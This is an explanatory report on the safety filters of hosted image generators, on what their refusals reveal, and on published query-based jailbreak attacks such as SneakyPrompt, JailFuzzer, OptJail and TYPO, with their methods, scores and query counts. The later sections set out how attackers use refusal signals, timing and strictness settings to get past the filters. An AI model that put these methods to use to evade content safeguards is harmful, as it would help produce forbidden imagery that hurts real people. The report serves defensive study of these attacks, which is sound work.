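# Opaque refusals and account bans as defences for hosted image generators

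## How does a hosted image generator block a request, and what can its provider control?

A hosted image generator is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions and that people can reach only through its provider's website or API (an interface through which other software sends requests). One example is the image tool in ChatGPT. People make 4 billion images a week with that tool and OpenAI's other products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Providers forbid some kinds of image. OpenAI's policies cover sexual content, hate, gore, extremism and deceptive pictures of real people, among other things. At that volume, only automatic checks can enforce these policies.

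Some users try to get round the checks by sending a request, looking at the reply, changing something and trying again. The provider decides what the reply contains and knows which account sent the request. Besides making its checks more accurate, it can therefore tell the user less and act against the account.

### The path of one request

A request goes through up to three stages before the user sees anything. A prompt filter checks the text and any uploaded image before the model generates anything. If the request passes, the generator makes an image. An image checker then examines it, and the service shows it only if the checker finds no violation. A harmless request, such as one for a castle-shaped birthday cake, passes both checks without the user noticing them.

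Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write this path as a function. Let x be the request, F the prompt filter, G the generator and H the image checker. F and H return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the symbol ⊥ stands for a blocked response. The service's reply T(x) is then:

T(x) = G(x), if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 0

T(x) = ⊥, in every other case

The user receives the image only if both checks pass. The formula uses the same symbol whether the filter or the checker blocks the request. A real service may word the two refusals differently, which would let the user learn which check stopped the request.

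A service has reasons to run both a prompt filter and an image checker. Prompt filters are cheap and convenient, as Li and colleagues note, and they stop a request before the provider pays to generate an image. But they check only the words, and a bland description can produce a gory picture, so the service also needs a checker that examines the picture itself. The formula also leaves out chance. Most generators draw a different picture each time they are given the same description, so a request that the checker blocks once may pass on a second try.

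OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document dated September 8, 2026 that sets out the model's safeguards and test results, describes a service that works this way. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses violations before they reach the image system. Inside the image system, a "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and pictures going in, and later the finished image. In the formula, the early refusal and the input check together make up F, and the output check is H. The service also analyses uploaded pictures and text in combination to catch malicious edits, because a photograph of a stranger and an editing instruction may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

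OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it. The details and figures here describe the September version.

### What the provider controls

All of these stages run on the provider's computers, so a user cannot read the filter's settings, turn it off or calculate which word triggered it. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that a person can only send inputs and see outputs. Anyone who types a description into ChatGPT has black-box access to its filters. An attacker with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal workings and use them to steer the wording of a request. Li and colleagues point out that deployed services rarely allow this.

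The provider also controls what the reply says and how long the user waits for it. It can name the rule that a request broke or say only that it cannot help. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reproduced a detailed error message that gave the stage of the block ("output"), the category ("sexual") and a request number to quote to the support team.

The provider also knows which account sent each request, because users sign in and software that calls the API sends a key. It can therefore count an account's requests, record its violations and close it. OpenAI says it does this for biological misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers examine conversations afterwards, using results from the image checks among other signals, and the company suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern of misuse.

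These controls don't affect a person who runs a model at home. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, for example, delete any filter that comes with it, and try a description ten thousand times overnight without a provider counting the attempts. Limits on replies and accounts therefore protect only the capabilities that a hosted model has and downloadable models lack. Greater realism is one such capability. OpenAI warns that the heightened realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes.

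### The attacker and the replies

These defences are meant to stop someone who has an account and black-box access and wants a forbidden picture. In a presentation on attacks against machine learning, Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, lists query access as one capability an attacker may have, along with control over the training data, the model or the source code. Here the attacker has only query access. They need a prompt that passes the filter and produces a picture that passes the checker but still shows what they wanted. The attack also fails if the prompt is so heavily disguised that the generator draws something innocent.

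An attacker can look for such a wording in two ways without seeing inside the service. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many variants of a request and uses each reply to choose the next. Li and colleagues describe these attacks as effective, but costly and vulnerable to monitoring. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the wording on other models and then sends it to the target with little or no probing, which avoids most of that exposure. Withholding information and punishing repeated violations mainly affect query-based attacks, because the attacker needs replies and an account that stays open long enough to get them.

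A few terms describe what passes between the user and the service:

- A query is one request sent to the service, whatever the reply. Asking for a red bicycle and then for the same bicycle in blue makes two queries.
- A flagged query is one that a filter or checker judges to break the rules, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a nurse asks for a training diagram of a bleeding wound and its dressing, and the prompt filter classifies the request as gore. That is a flagged query.
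- A false flag is a flagged query that in fact broke no rule. If the provider's rules allow medical illustrations, the nurse's diagram is one.
- Score feedback is a reply that includes a number or severity level from the classifier. The nurse might read that her request scored 0.62 for violence, against a limit of 0.50. She takes out the word "bleeding", the score falls to 0.55, and she knows she is getting closer.
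- Decision feedback is a reply that shows only whether the service blocked the query. The nurse takes out the same word, gets the same refusal, and cannot tell whether the change helped.

The error message on the developer forum falls between the last two, since it gives a category and a stage but no number. Decision feedback is close to the least a provider can reveal, because as long as the provider delivers the pictures it allows, the user can see whether one arrived. The provider could return a harmless substitute instead of a refusal, but the user would still see that it was the wrong picture.

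A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block many innocent requests. If each of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images came from one request, and the filter wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, it would block about 400,000 innocent requests a week. Any penalty for flagged requests would also fall on the users who sent these innocent requests.

### How often the checks fail in testing

OpenAI tested the Images 2.5 service end to end with prompts it wrote to elicit forbidden images. It tested both models in the release, Sunburst and Flare, and used the older Images 2.0 as a baseline.

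| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The generator produced a harmless picture for most of these hostile prompts instead of refusing them. The outcome depends heavily on the subject. Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones, which usually resulted in a harmless picture.

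OpenAI reports that no difference in the share of unsafe images shown is statistically significant, including the fall of a third from 1.64% to 1.09%. This is partly because the numbers are small. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but the percentages in that category fit a set of as few as 39 prompts, in which 2.56% would be a single image. OpenAI also acknowledges that the automatic labels may contain errors.

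OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) shows how much each layer catches. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from hostile prompts, and an automatic grader found that 685 broke the rules. On its own, the image layer would have caught 598 of these (87.3%), and the prompt layer 529 (77.2%). Together they would have caught 658 (96.1%), leaving 27 that would have reached the user. If the two layers' misses were unrelated, about 20 images would have got past both, so the layers fail on the same requests somewhat more often than expected by chance. Still, the image layer would have caught 129 of the 156 images that the prompt layer missed.

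Those 27 images are 0.9% of everything generated in the April test. The 1.64% for Images 2.0 in the September card comes from a different evaluation, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether the service got worse.

The April card also covers a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. OpenAI had trained it to turn hostile requests into safe ones, and only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0% in the standard mode. The two layers missed 12.5% of those violations, about three times the share they missed in the standard mode. The final outputs were almost equally safe, at 99.2% against 99.1%. The modes may still look different to someone probing the filters, because a harmless substitute gives no clear sign that any check was involved.

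### What a fixed test leaves out

OpenAI limits its September findings to "a fixed adversarial test set" and to the safeguards in place at the time. Such a test counts how many prompts on a list get through. It doesn't measure whether someone who wants a particular picture, and keeps trying after a refusal, eventually gets it.

If, for illustration, every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe image, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0109)^n. This is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 63 and 67% after 100. At the older model's 1.64%, an attacker would reach a 50% chance after 42 attempts, so cutting the failure rate by a third would add 21 attempts.

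Real attempts are not independent. The calculation overstates the risk from simple repetition, because the 1.09% is an average over very different prompts and many requests would fail however often someone repeated them. But it understates the risk from an attacker who learns, keeping the wording that came closest and dropping the wording that the filter caught. That attacker's fiftieth attempt can have far better odds than the first, and how much the odds improve depends on how much the replies reveal about the filter.

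A fixed list of prompts cannot capture the kind of persistence seen in a June 2026 case. Mindgard, a British AI security start-up, slightly altered a widely shared prompt that people had used to make funny pictures. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then produced sexualised and graphically violent images. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries the BBC's report, adds that, according to the researchers, the prompt still produced disturbing content after further small changes. One case gives no success rate, and the researchers were professionals, but their reported method of making repeated small changes requires patience more than inside knowledge.

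More accurate checks make each attempt less likely to succeed. The provider can also make each attempt less informative, or make attempts scarcer and riskier. With an opaque refusal, the provider does not disclose which rule, stage or part of the request caused the block. When the image checker flags a finished picture, the provider can blur or withhold it. Rate limits cap how many queries an account can send in a given time. Strikes are recorded violations that count toward a warning, suspension or ban, so each flagged query brings the attacker closer to losing the account. A provider that compares new queries with earlier ones (stateful detection) may recognise an attacker's search in progress.

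## What do today's services reveal when they refuse?

Every refusal reveals that the service blocked the query. Many reveal more, through codes that providers write for software developers or through signals that need no message, such as how long the user waited.

### Eight signals

Suppose again that a nurse asks for a diagram of a bleeding wound and the service mistakes it for gore. The reply could give her up to eight signals:

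- Whether the service blocked the query (decision feedback).
- The stage. If the prompt filter blocked her, she needs different words. If the image checker did, her words passed and only the picture failed, so the same words might work on a second try.
- The category. The label "violence" suggests that "bleeding" caused the trouble and "dressing" did not. An attacker usually knows which rule they are trying to break, so they learn most from a category they did not expect.
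- A severity score or level (score feedback).
- The number of pictures. If she asks for six and receives four, the image checker probably blocked two.
- The charge. If a provider bills only for requests that reach the generator, her account balance reveals the stage.
- The response time. A refusal that arrives at once probably came before the generator started work.
- A warning on the account. It shows that the provider is counting flagged queries, and perhaps how many more it will tolerate.

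Information theory offers a rough way to compare these signals. A reply with k possible outcomes carries at most log₂ k bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A reply that shows only whether a request was blocked therefore carries at most one bit. A batch of ten pictures has eleven possible outcomes, from none delivered to all ten, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits. A reply that the attacker could have predicted carries much less.

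The number of pictures delivered from a batch gives an attacker a rough score for a wording. Suppose a service checks ten pictures separately and delivers the ones that pass. If k arrive, the attacker can estimate the wording's pass rate as p = k/10, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/10). Four pictures out of ten give an estimate of 40%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. That is enough to separate a wording that almost always fails from one that passes half the time, and it takes one query instead of ten. Large batches are easy to get, since xAI's *Image & Video Overview* (November 2026) allows up to ten pictures per request.

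Response time is hard to hide. Scenario, a platform that offers other companies' image models, explains in *Content Policy & Copyright* that a job blocked before rendering fails quickly, while one blocked after rendering fails late, sometimes near the end of the progress bar. On Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, an image typically takes 10 to 30 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models*. A refusal there within two seconds almost certainly came from the prompt filter, whatever its wording. The provider could delay early refusals until an image would normally be ready, but innocent users would then wait up to half a minute to learn that they had to rephrase.

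### What developers receive

According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide to using the GPT Image 2.5 models through the API, a moderation error can include the moderation stage ("input", "output" or, rarely, "unknown") and broad categories such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence. OpenAI does not include its classifiers' internal labels or scores.

The error that a developer posted in *API Issue*, from the older gpt-image-2 model, has the same format. The developer had asked for six pictures and received none. In other cases, the developer writes, the API delivers fewer pictures than requested and gives no reason, though users can still count how many are missing. OpenAI's refusals used to contain less information. An earlier forum post, *DALL-E API*, shows an error from its previous image models with an empty message and an empty code.

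Google publishes the most detailed scheme of refusal codes, for the image models on its cloud platform Vertex AI. It lists 23 numeric codes in 13 categories. Eleven codes mean that a filter blocked the prompt, eleven mean that it blocked the picture, and one covers both. Violence, for example, has one code for prompts and another for pictures. Including success, a reply can take 24 forms and carry up to 4.6 bits of information. But an attacker who wants a gory picture will usually expect a violence code, and so learns mainly whether the filter blocked the prompt or the picture.

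Google also distinguishes its filters from the model's own refusals. When the model refuses, it usually returns a sentence of text, and the reply has the same finish code as an ordinary completed response. When a filter blocks a prompt or image, the API returns a separate block reason. A developer can therefore tell whether the refusal came from the model, the prompt filter or the image checker.

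In Microsoft's examples for Azure, which sells access to OpenAI's image models, blocked prompts and blocked pictures return the same error code but different messages. The message for a blocked prompt is that the task failed because of the safety system, while the one for a blocked picture is that the system filtered the generated image. These sample replies are timestamped October 2023, before any of the models on the page existed, so current replies may differ.

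Microsoft's API reference goes further and includes fields for the category and a severity level from "very low" to "high". The fields belong to OpenAI's older DALL-E models, and Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, so its successors may not return them. Even when Azure sent severity levels, they did not always explain the refusal. CodeKidz (2024), in *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, posted a refusal in which Azure had blocked a request despite rating it "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

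Other companies reveal which stage of checking a request failed, but not which rule it broke. *Error handling*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes the error messages for the image generator Nova Canvas. Developers get one message if they need to adjust the text and another if they need a different input image, so they can tell which part of the request failed. If the image checker blocks any pictures, the reply also shows whether it blocked all of them or only some.

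Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, returns "Request Moderated" when it flags the input and "Content Moderated" when it flags the finished picture. It charges for neither, according to its *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (June 2026), so users learn nothing from the bill that they couldn't already tell from the status.

Runway, which sells image and video generation, explains its failure codes in *Task Failures*. A code beginning SAFETY.INPUT means that Runway rejected something the user sent, and SAFETY.OUTPUT means that it rejected the result. The last part of the code gives the likely source, such as the text. Runway reports only the first input that fails, so a user who corrects the text may then find that the image fails too. Runway also warns that the last part can be wrong. For example, a code may point to the text in a request that contained none. An attacker who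 trusted an incorrect code would waste queries changing the wrong input.

Runway's billing also doesn't reveal whether a request was blocked, because Runway charges as many credits for a blocked request as for a successful one, according to its *Content Moderation System* page. An older version of the page promised refunds.

Luma AI comes closest to an opaque refusal. Its *Error handling* lists a single code, "content_moderated", for any prompt or input image that breaks the rules, and gives no category.

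The table shows what each company's public documentation describes in 2026. A dash means that the documentation does not describe the signal.

| Service | Stage | Category | Score or severity | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, image API | Yes | Yes, broad | Withheld | Short batches, according to a developer |
| Google, Vertex AI | Yes, for 22 of 23 codes | Yes, 13 categories | Optional on Imagen models, for allowed content only | Separates model refusals from filter blocks |
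| Microsoft, Azure | Yes, by the wording | Only in older fields | Only in older fields | – |
| AWS, Nova Canvas | Yes | – | – | Text or input image; all or some pictures |
| Black Forest Labs, API | Yes | – | – | No charge for blocks |
| Runway, API | Yes | – | – | Likely source; full charge for blocks |
| Luma AI, API | Input only | – | – | – |
| Adobe, Firefly app | – | – | – | Advice to reword the prompt |
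| Microsoft, Bing Image Creator | – | – | – | – |
| xAI, image API | – | – | – | – |

The dashes for Bing and xAI indicate missing information, not opaque refusals. Microsoft's content policy for Bing Image Creator lists forbidden subjects, such as gore and adult content, but doesn't describe the reply to a blocked request. xAI's overview covers prices and features but doesn't discuss refusals.

### Do APIs reveal more than apps?

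Companies document their API errors far more thoroughly than the messages in their apps. Microsoft, for example, publishes sample refusals for Azure but none for Bing.

Adobe's image app, Firefly, gives users little information about why it refused a prompt. For the error "We can't process this prompt", Adobe's help page (April 2026) advises users to reword the prompt in line with its guidelines and try again, but doesn't explain how to find out which word or rule caused the error. A different message, "Prompt declined", appears in *P: Problem with Prompt Declined error for generations*, a thread started by GermanInColorado (2026) on Adobe's community forum. It tells users that one or more of their words may break the guidelines. People received it after asking Firefly to mow the grass around a building or restore an old photograph.

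Firefly's refusals often had causes other than the prompt's wording. One user found that a prompt worked alone but failed with any reference image. An Adobe community manager later confirmed that the error appeared consistently when people uploaded a reference image to the Firefly Image 5 model, and that most of the affected requests broke no rule. In another case, an edit went through after the manager changed "lessen amount" to "reduce the number" in the prompt. Adobe staff were finding trigger words by trial and error and collecting them for the product team.

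AI Studio, Google's browser tool for trying out its models, can be similarly vague, even though its users are mostly developers. In *Persistent 'Other Block Reason' error on Nano Banana Pro*, foraiuse (2026) described a block whose only explanation was "other". The user had uploaded photographs of clothes laid flat, with no people in them. The user tried several changes, including shortening the prompt, rewriting it, creating a new API key and removing the photographs. Of these, only removing the photographs worked, which suggested that they had triggered the block. The user still could not tell whether Google had changed its filter or flagged the account for the repeated failures.

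OpenAI recommends that developers build this difference into their own products. It advises most of them to show end users a generic main message, and to use the stage and category for logs, support, analytics and light hints. However, the sample code in the same guide includes separate hints for harassment, blocked inputs and blocked outputs. An app that showed these hints to its users would reveal the stage of most blocks. Runway also asks developers to treat its codes as diagnostic and not to show them to users.

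Developers need the details of a refusal to fix their products. If an app fails for a customer, the developer must find out whether the customer's text, an uploaded photograph or the generated picture caused the block. Developers also answer for requests that other people write. Runway suspends accounts that send too many blocked requests, and recommends that developers check requests before passing them on. Checking is difficult for a developer who can't tell which requests were at fault.

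Programs that call an API also need to distinguish refusals from temporary breakdowns, because they should try again after a breakdown but should not repeat a blocked request unchanged. OpenAI, Runway and Luma AI all tell developers which errors to retry. If a provider disguised its refusals as breakdowns, correctly written programs would keep resending the same blocked requests. So although a provider can hide which rule a request broke and at what stage it was blocked, it can hardly hide that moderation caused the failure.

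Leaving details out of an app's refusals doesn't hide them from an attacker who can open a developer account with the same company. Companies put some limits on developer access. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before using the image models, and Microsoft makes customers apply for some of its models.

What an attacker learns from the API may also not apply to the app. In *API Issue*, a developer reports that the API refused a prompt even on the looser of OpenAI's two moderation settings, but ChatGPT produced the picture from the same text. Others in the thread reported similar differences, while one person who used only the API had no such trouble. These are a few users' experiences, and chance may explain some of them, but they suggest that the API and the app do not apply identical checks.

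### Moderation settings as a measuring tool

Several APIs let the customer choose how strict the filters are. OpenAI's "moderation" setting has two values, "auto" and the less restrictive "low". Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three thresholds for its Imagen models and separate controls over whether people may appear. Runway lets developers relax its checks on recognisable public figures. Black Forest Labs' "safety_tolerance" defaults to 2. Its scale runs from 0, the strictest, to 6 in the API documentation, though the company's help page gives 5 as the maximum.

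These settings exist because customers such as a publisher of crime novels and a maker of colouring books need different limits. But they also let a user estimate how the service rates a request by sending it at several setting levels and noting where it starts to pass.

With seven tolerance levels, a request has eight possible results, because it can first pass at any level from 0 to 6 or never pass. If a stricter level blocks everything that a looser one blocks, a user can find which result applies in three queries by halving the possibilities each time, since 2³ = 8. Suppose a request for a battle scene passes at level 4 but not at level 3. If a milder wording passes at level 3, the user knows that the change reduced the severity, even though each reply showed only whether the service blocked the query. Chance makes the result less reliable when the image checker makes the decision.

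This method doesn't show how far a request lies beyond the loosest setting's limit, because a request that fails there also fails at every other setting. An attacker can use the settings to approach that limit from the permitted side, but gets no guidance from them once every setting blocks the request.

Google also returns its optional safety scores only for content that it has not filtered. Customers can request these rounded scores in categories such as violence, weapons and drugs, but they are off by default. Reason codes for blocked content are on by default, so a blocked user receives a category but no score.

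OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a tool, separate from its image generator, that returns category scores for submitted content so that developers can build their own filters. Someone could score a prompt there before sending it to the image generator. The scores would be more useful the more closely the tool's judgements match those of the image service.

### How common are opaque refusals?

None of the APIs with documented refusals is fully opaque. Even Luma AI's single code shows that the problem was in the input. But partial opacity is common. Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Runway and Luma AI document no category, and OpenAI withholds its scores.

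Vague messages are more common in apps, especially where one company resells another's model. Scenario (June 2026) tells customers that it cannot see why a provider rejected a particular prompt, and that some blocked jobs return nothing. Runway gives less specific errors for other companies' models because it receives limited diagnostic information about them.

The companies rarely present vagueness as a defence against attackers. Runway's stated concern is that its failure codes may be inaccurate. OpenAI says its error details do not expose internal labels or scores. This fits a security motive, but OpenAI doesn't explain the choice. Adobe's misleading message was a fault that the company set out to fix.

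To keep attackers from learning from its refusals, a provider would need more than a vague message. It would also have to make early and late refusals take equally long, withhold a whole batch when one picture fails, and stop customers from comparing strictness settings. None of the services in the table documents all of these measures, so the opaque refusal is still a proposal as a complete defence.

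## How do attackers use the replies, and how many queries do they need?

An attacker can carry out a query-based attack by hand or with a program. Researchers have written several such programs to test safety filters, and most of them repeat four steps:

1. Propose a variant of the request.
2. Send it to the service.
3. Score the reply.
4. Keep what raised the score and use it to propose the next variant.

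The search ends when a reply scores well enough or when the program reaches its query limit.

### Two goals, one score

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) counts a prompt as successful only if it both passes the checks and produces the intended picture. The paper uses a harmless rule as an example, a ban on pictures of cats and dogs. Suppose an attacker asks for a cat on a windowsill and the service refuses. A vaguer wording passes but produces an empty windowsill, so the attack succeeds only when a third wording passes and produces the cat.

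The attacker has to move the wording further from "cat" after the refusal and closer to it after the picture of the empty windowsill. The attacker knows which correction to make because only one of the two failures returned a picture.

A program needs a number to work with. Most of these attacks use CLIP, a freely available model that measures how well a picture matches a description. Let x be the variant, t the description of the picture the attacker wants, and T(x) the service's reply, with ⊥ again standing for a blocked response. The score that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, use is then:

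score(x) = similarity of T(x) to t, if a picture arrives

score(x) = 0, if T(x) = ⊥

Yang and colleagues count a picture as a match if its similarity score is above 0.26, and three later attacks kept that threshold. It is close to the 0.298 that Stable Diffusion averaged on the original forbidden prompts with its filter removed. The threshold also agrees fairly well with human judgement. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, had four people rate 200 pictures. The raters judged that 78 of the 89 pictures scoring above 0.26 fully matched the description.

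The attacker calculates the similarity on their own computer, so each picture delivered gives them graded feedback on the second goal, even if the provider strips every score from its refusals. On the first goal, the formula gives every refusal the same value, whatever its wording, so an attack that uses it already treats all refusals as opaque.

### SneakyPrompt

SneakyPrompt, an early automated attack on these filters, replaces the words most likely to trigger them. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices to earn higher rewards, to find replacements that work.

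If the service returns a picture, the reward is the picture's similarity to the target description, which is about 0.27 for a good match. If the service blocks the query, the reward is −q/(10Q), where q is the number of the current attempt and Q is the limit, which was 60 in the main tests. The reward is therefore −0.01 for a refusal on the sixth attempt and −0.1 for one on the last. After five refusals in a row, the program starts again and replaces one more word. It never uses the category of a refusal, the stage at which it occurred or any explanation for it.

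Yang and colleagues tested the program on Stable Diffusion with six different filters and on OpenAI's DALL·E 2, mostly using 200 forbidden prompts that ChatGPT wrote. The program always got past a simple keyword list, in 2.3 queries on average, and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, in 9.5. Against a trained text classifier, it succeeded 79% of the time and needed 19.7 queries on average. Against DALL·E 2, it succeeded on 57% of the prompts and needed 24.5 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 20.9, so some searches were much shorter or longer.

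Against the built-in filter, a brute-force search needed 1,094 queries on average, about 115 times as many as the version that used reinforcement learning to learn from the replies. Part of the difference came from rules for stopping early.

Another version of SneakyPrompt compares the new wording with the original on the attacker's computer, and queries the service only to find out whether it blocks the result. This version needed 2.2 queries against the built-in filter and still succeeded 96% of the time, although its pictures resembled the intended ones less closely. An attacker could therefore run most of this search using only decision feedback, without seeing any pictures.

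Once an attacker has used these queries to find a prompt that works, they can use it again. Prompts that had passed a text filter kept passing it. Against most of the image checkers, reused prompts worked about 50% to 70% of the time, both in Yang and colleagues' tests and in later ones. They sometimes failed because the generator produces a different image each time. On DALL·E 2, every reused prompt worked.

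### Searches led by language models

SneakyPrompt's replacements often produce odd-looking text, and newer filters check the meaning of the whole request. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SneakyPrompt got 97% of its prompts past a keyword list but only 8.9% past ShieldLM, a filter built on a language model. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tests seven recent generators against attacks that try to get harmful text into pictures. Compared with sending the request unchanged, SneakyPrompt raised the success rate by at most six percentage points, while the paper's own attack raised it by 16 to 48 points.

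Later attacks have a language model rewrite the whole request. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, JailFuzzer. After each reply, a model that can interpret pictures decides whether the service blocked the query. If the query was blocked, the program looks for a wording more likely to pass. If the service returned the wrong picture, the program looks for a wording closer to the original meaning.

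JailFuzzer also keeps a record of the prompts that passed and failed. A second language model uses these examples to imitate the filter and rank new candidates, and the program sends only the highest-ranked one. Dong and colleagues write that this reduces query costs and "the risk of access denial". The program makes four attempts at each target in the first round. It then returns to the targets that failed for up to five more rounds of ten attempts, using what it has since learned from other targets. On DALL·E 3 it succeeded with 82% of prompts and needed 15.3 queries on average.

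Zhang and colleagues' attack, MJA, prepares 49 candidate prompts in advance. It tries five of them and uses the results to fit a statistical model that predicts how the rest would score. It then sends the most promising candidate and updates the predictions after each failure. Even an unexplained refusal helps the attacker, because it lowers the predicted score of similar candidates. In tests on an open model with two filters, trying the candidates one after another took 19 queries on average. Using the predictions reduced this to about 8, and the success rate fell only from 83% to 81%.

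Opaque refusals would not hide any information that SneakyPrompt, JailFuzzer or MJA uses, since all three rely only on whether a prompt was blocked and on the picture delivered if it wasn't. All three also assume that the service withholds flagged pictures, for example by returning a black image.

Chen and colleagues' attack, OptJail, has more to lose. It uses the filter's decision, the filter's written reason for a rejection, the CLIP score of any picture and a list of the last ten failures. All of this goes into the instructions for the language model that writes the next variant. The researchers added these signals one at a time, using open models and the ShieldLM filter:

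- Repeated rewriting with no feedback got 47% of prompts past the text filter and took 22.4 queries per success.
- Adding the text filter's feedback raised the rate to 91.5% and cut the count to 14.5.
- Adding the CLIP score cut the count to 11.3. The pictures matched better, but the success rate slipped to 88%.
- Adding the list of failures raised the rate to 99% and cut the count to 8.5.

An opaque refusal would remove the written reason and hide whether the text filter or the image checker had blocked the query. OptJail needs that information to choose between its separate methods for each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with a plain yes or no, the program falls back on generic rewriting. The figure of 22.4 queries without feedback probably overstates how much an opaque refusal would hinder the attack, because that test also removed the CLIP score and the list of failures, which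 an attacker would still have.

OptJail usually succeeds within a few queries. It succeeded 63% of the time with at most 5 queries, 78% with 10, and 99% with 50.

If the generator returns a harmless substitute, the attack program treats it as a sign that the wording has drifted too far and keeps searching. Chen and colleagues tested OptJail on three methods that alter a generator to draw such substitutes instead of refusing. The attack still succeeded in 59.5% to 90.5% of cases, averaging 2.9 to 13 queries.

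### Counts on current commercial services

Many of these tests used open models or DALL·E 3, which is now old. *TYPO* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on four commercial generators: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. OpenAI has since released Images 2.5 and 2.6, so the paper's results do not cover OpenAI's latest safeguards.

The TYPO attack tries to make an image generator produce pictures that contain readable harmful text, such as instructions, rather than forbidden scenes. The attacker sees only a picture or a rejection. A separate AI model scores each picture from 0 to 5 for how harmful and usable its text is. A rejection scores 0, and the search stops at 4. On requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, TYPO succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. Across all the tests, it needed an average of 2.4 queries per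 request. On GPT-Image-2, an attack cost less than $0.04.

TYPO depends little on learning from the replies. On GPT-Image-2, a version that made no repeated attempts succeeded 62% of the time. A version that tried random combinations of the same rewriting strategies reached 89% after an average of 7.3 rounds, and the full search reached 95% after an average of 3.1. An opaque refusal would remove none of the signals TYPO uses. Even if the attacker learned only that an attempt had failed, the random version would still work most of the time.

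The table gives the main counts. "Decision" means whether the service blocked the query, and "picture" means any picture it delivered.

| Attack | Tested by | Target | Feedback used | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, built-in filter | Decision, picture | 100% | 9.5 |
| SneakyPrompt | Yang and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | Decision, picture | 57% | 24.5 |
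| SneakyPrompt | Zhang and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Decision, picture | 55% | 28 |
| JailFuzzer | Dong and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Decision, picture | 82% | 15.3 |
| MJA | Zhang and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Decision, picture | 78% | 7 |
| OptJail | Chen and colleagues | FLUX.1-schnell (open model) with ShieldLM | Decision, written reason, picture | 99%, text filter only | 8.5 |
| SneakyPrompt | Xie and colleagues | GPT-Image-2 | Decision, picture | 13% | 31.9 rounds |
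| MJA | Xie and colleagues | GPT-Image-2 | Decision, picture | 33% | 23.2 rounds |
| JailFuzzer | Xie and colleagues | GPT-Image-2 | Decision, picture | 61% | 28.6 rounds |
| TYPO | Xie and colleagues | GPT-Image-2 | Decision, picture | 95% | 2.6 (3.1 rounds) |
| TYPO | Xie and colleagues | Nano Banana Pro | Decision, picture | 96% | 2.6 rounds |

OptJail also succeeded on DALL·E 3 with 84% of its prompts, but that was a transfer attack, with prompts prepared on open models.

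The rows are only roughly comparable. Xie and colleagues mostly count rounds of rewriting, and a round may not send exactly one query. They also used the older attacks to produce pictures of text, which SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer were not designed to do, so the low success rates don't show how well those attacks would now do at their original task. Chen and colleagues compared attacks by running time because the methods query different parts of the system, so their query counts aren't comparable.

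An average can also hide the cost of failed searches. If successful searches take c queries on average, a share p of searches succeeds and each failed search uses m queries, then the full cost of one success is:

c + m(1 − p)/p

If SneakyPrompt's 24.5 queries on DALL·E 2 cover only successful searches, and every failed search ran to the limit of 60, an attacker would need about 69 queries per success, counting those in failed searches. The same calculation for JailFuzzer on DALL·E 3, with a limit of 54, gives about 27 instead of 15.3. These are upper estimates, since some failed searches stop early.

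Some attackers may not need a search. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports 150 attempts in each of five categories, using prompts in ordinary language. On Google's Gemini, between 50% and 71% of the attempts succeeded, or one success per 1.4 to 2 attempts, which is fewer attempts than for any search in the table. But these attempts used a variety of prompts that suited each category, while a search has to produce one particular picture that the service may have already refused.

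### Searching over pixels

All of these attacks search for words. If the service accepts uploads, as it must to edit a user's photograph, an attacker can also search for small changes to the pixels that leave the picture looking the same to a person but may change how the provider's input check classifies it.

A pixel search uses the same loop as a prompt search, but it has far more to search. A prompt may have a few dozen words, while a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million numbers. A plain refusal doesn't show which of them to change, so a pixel search usually needs many more queries.

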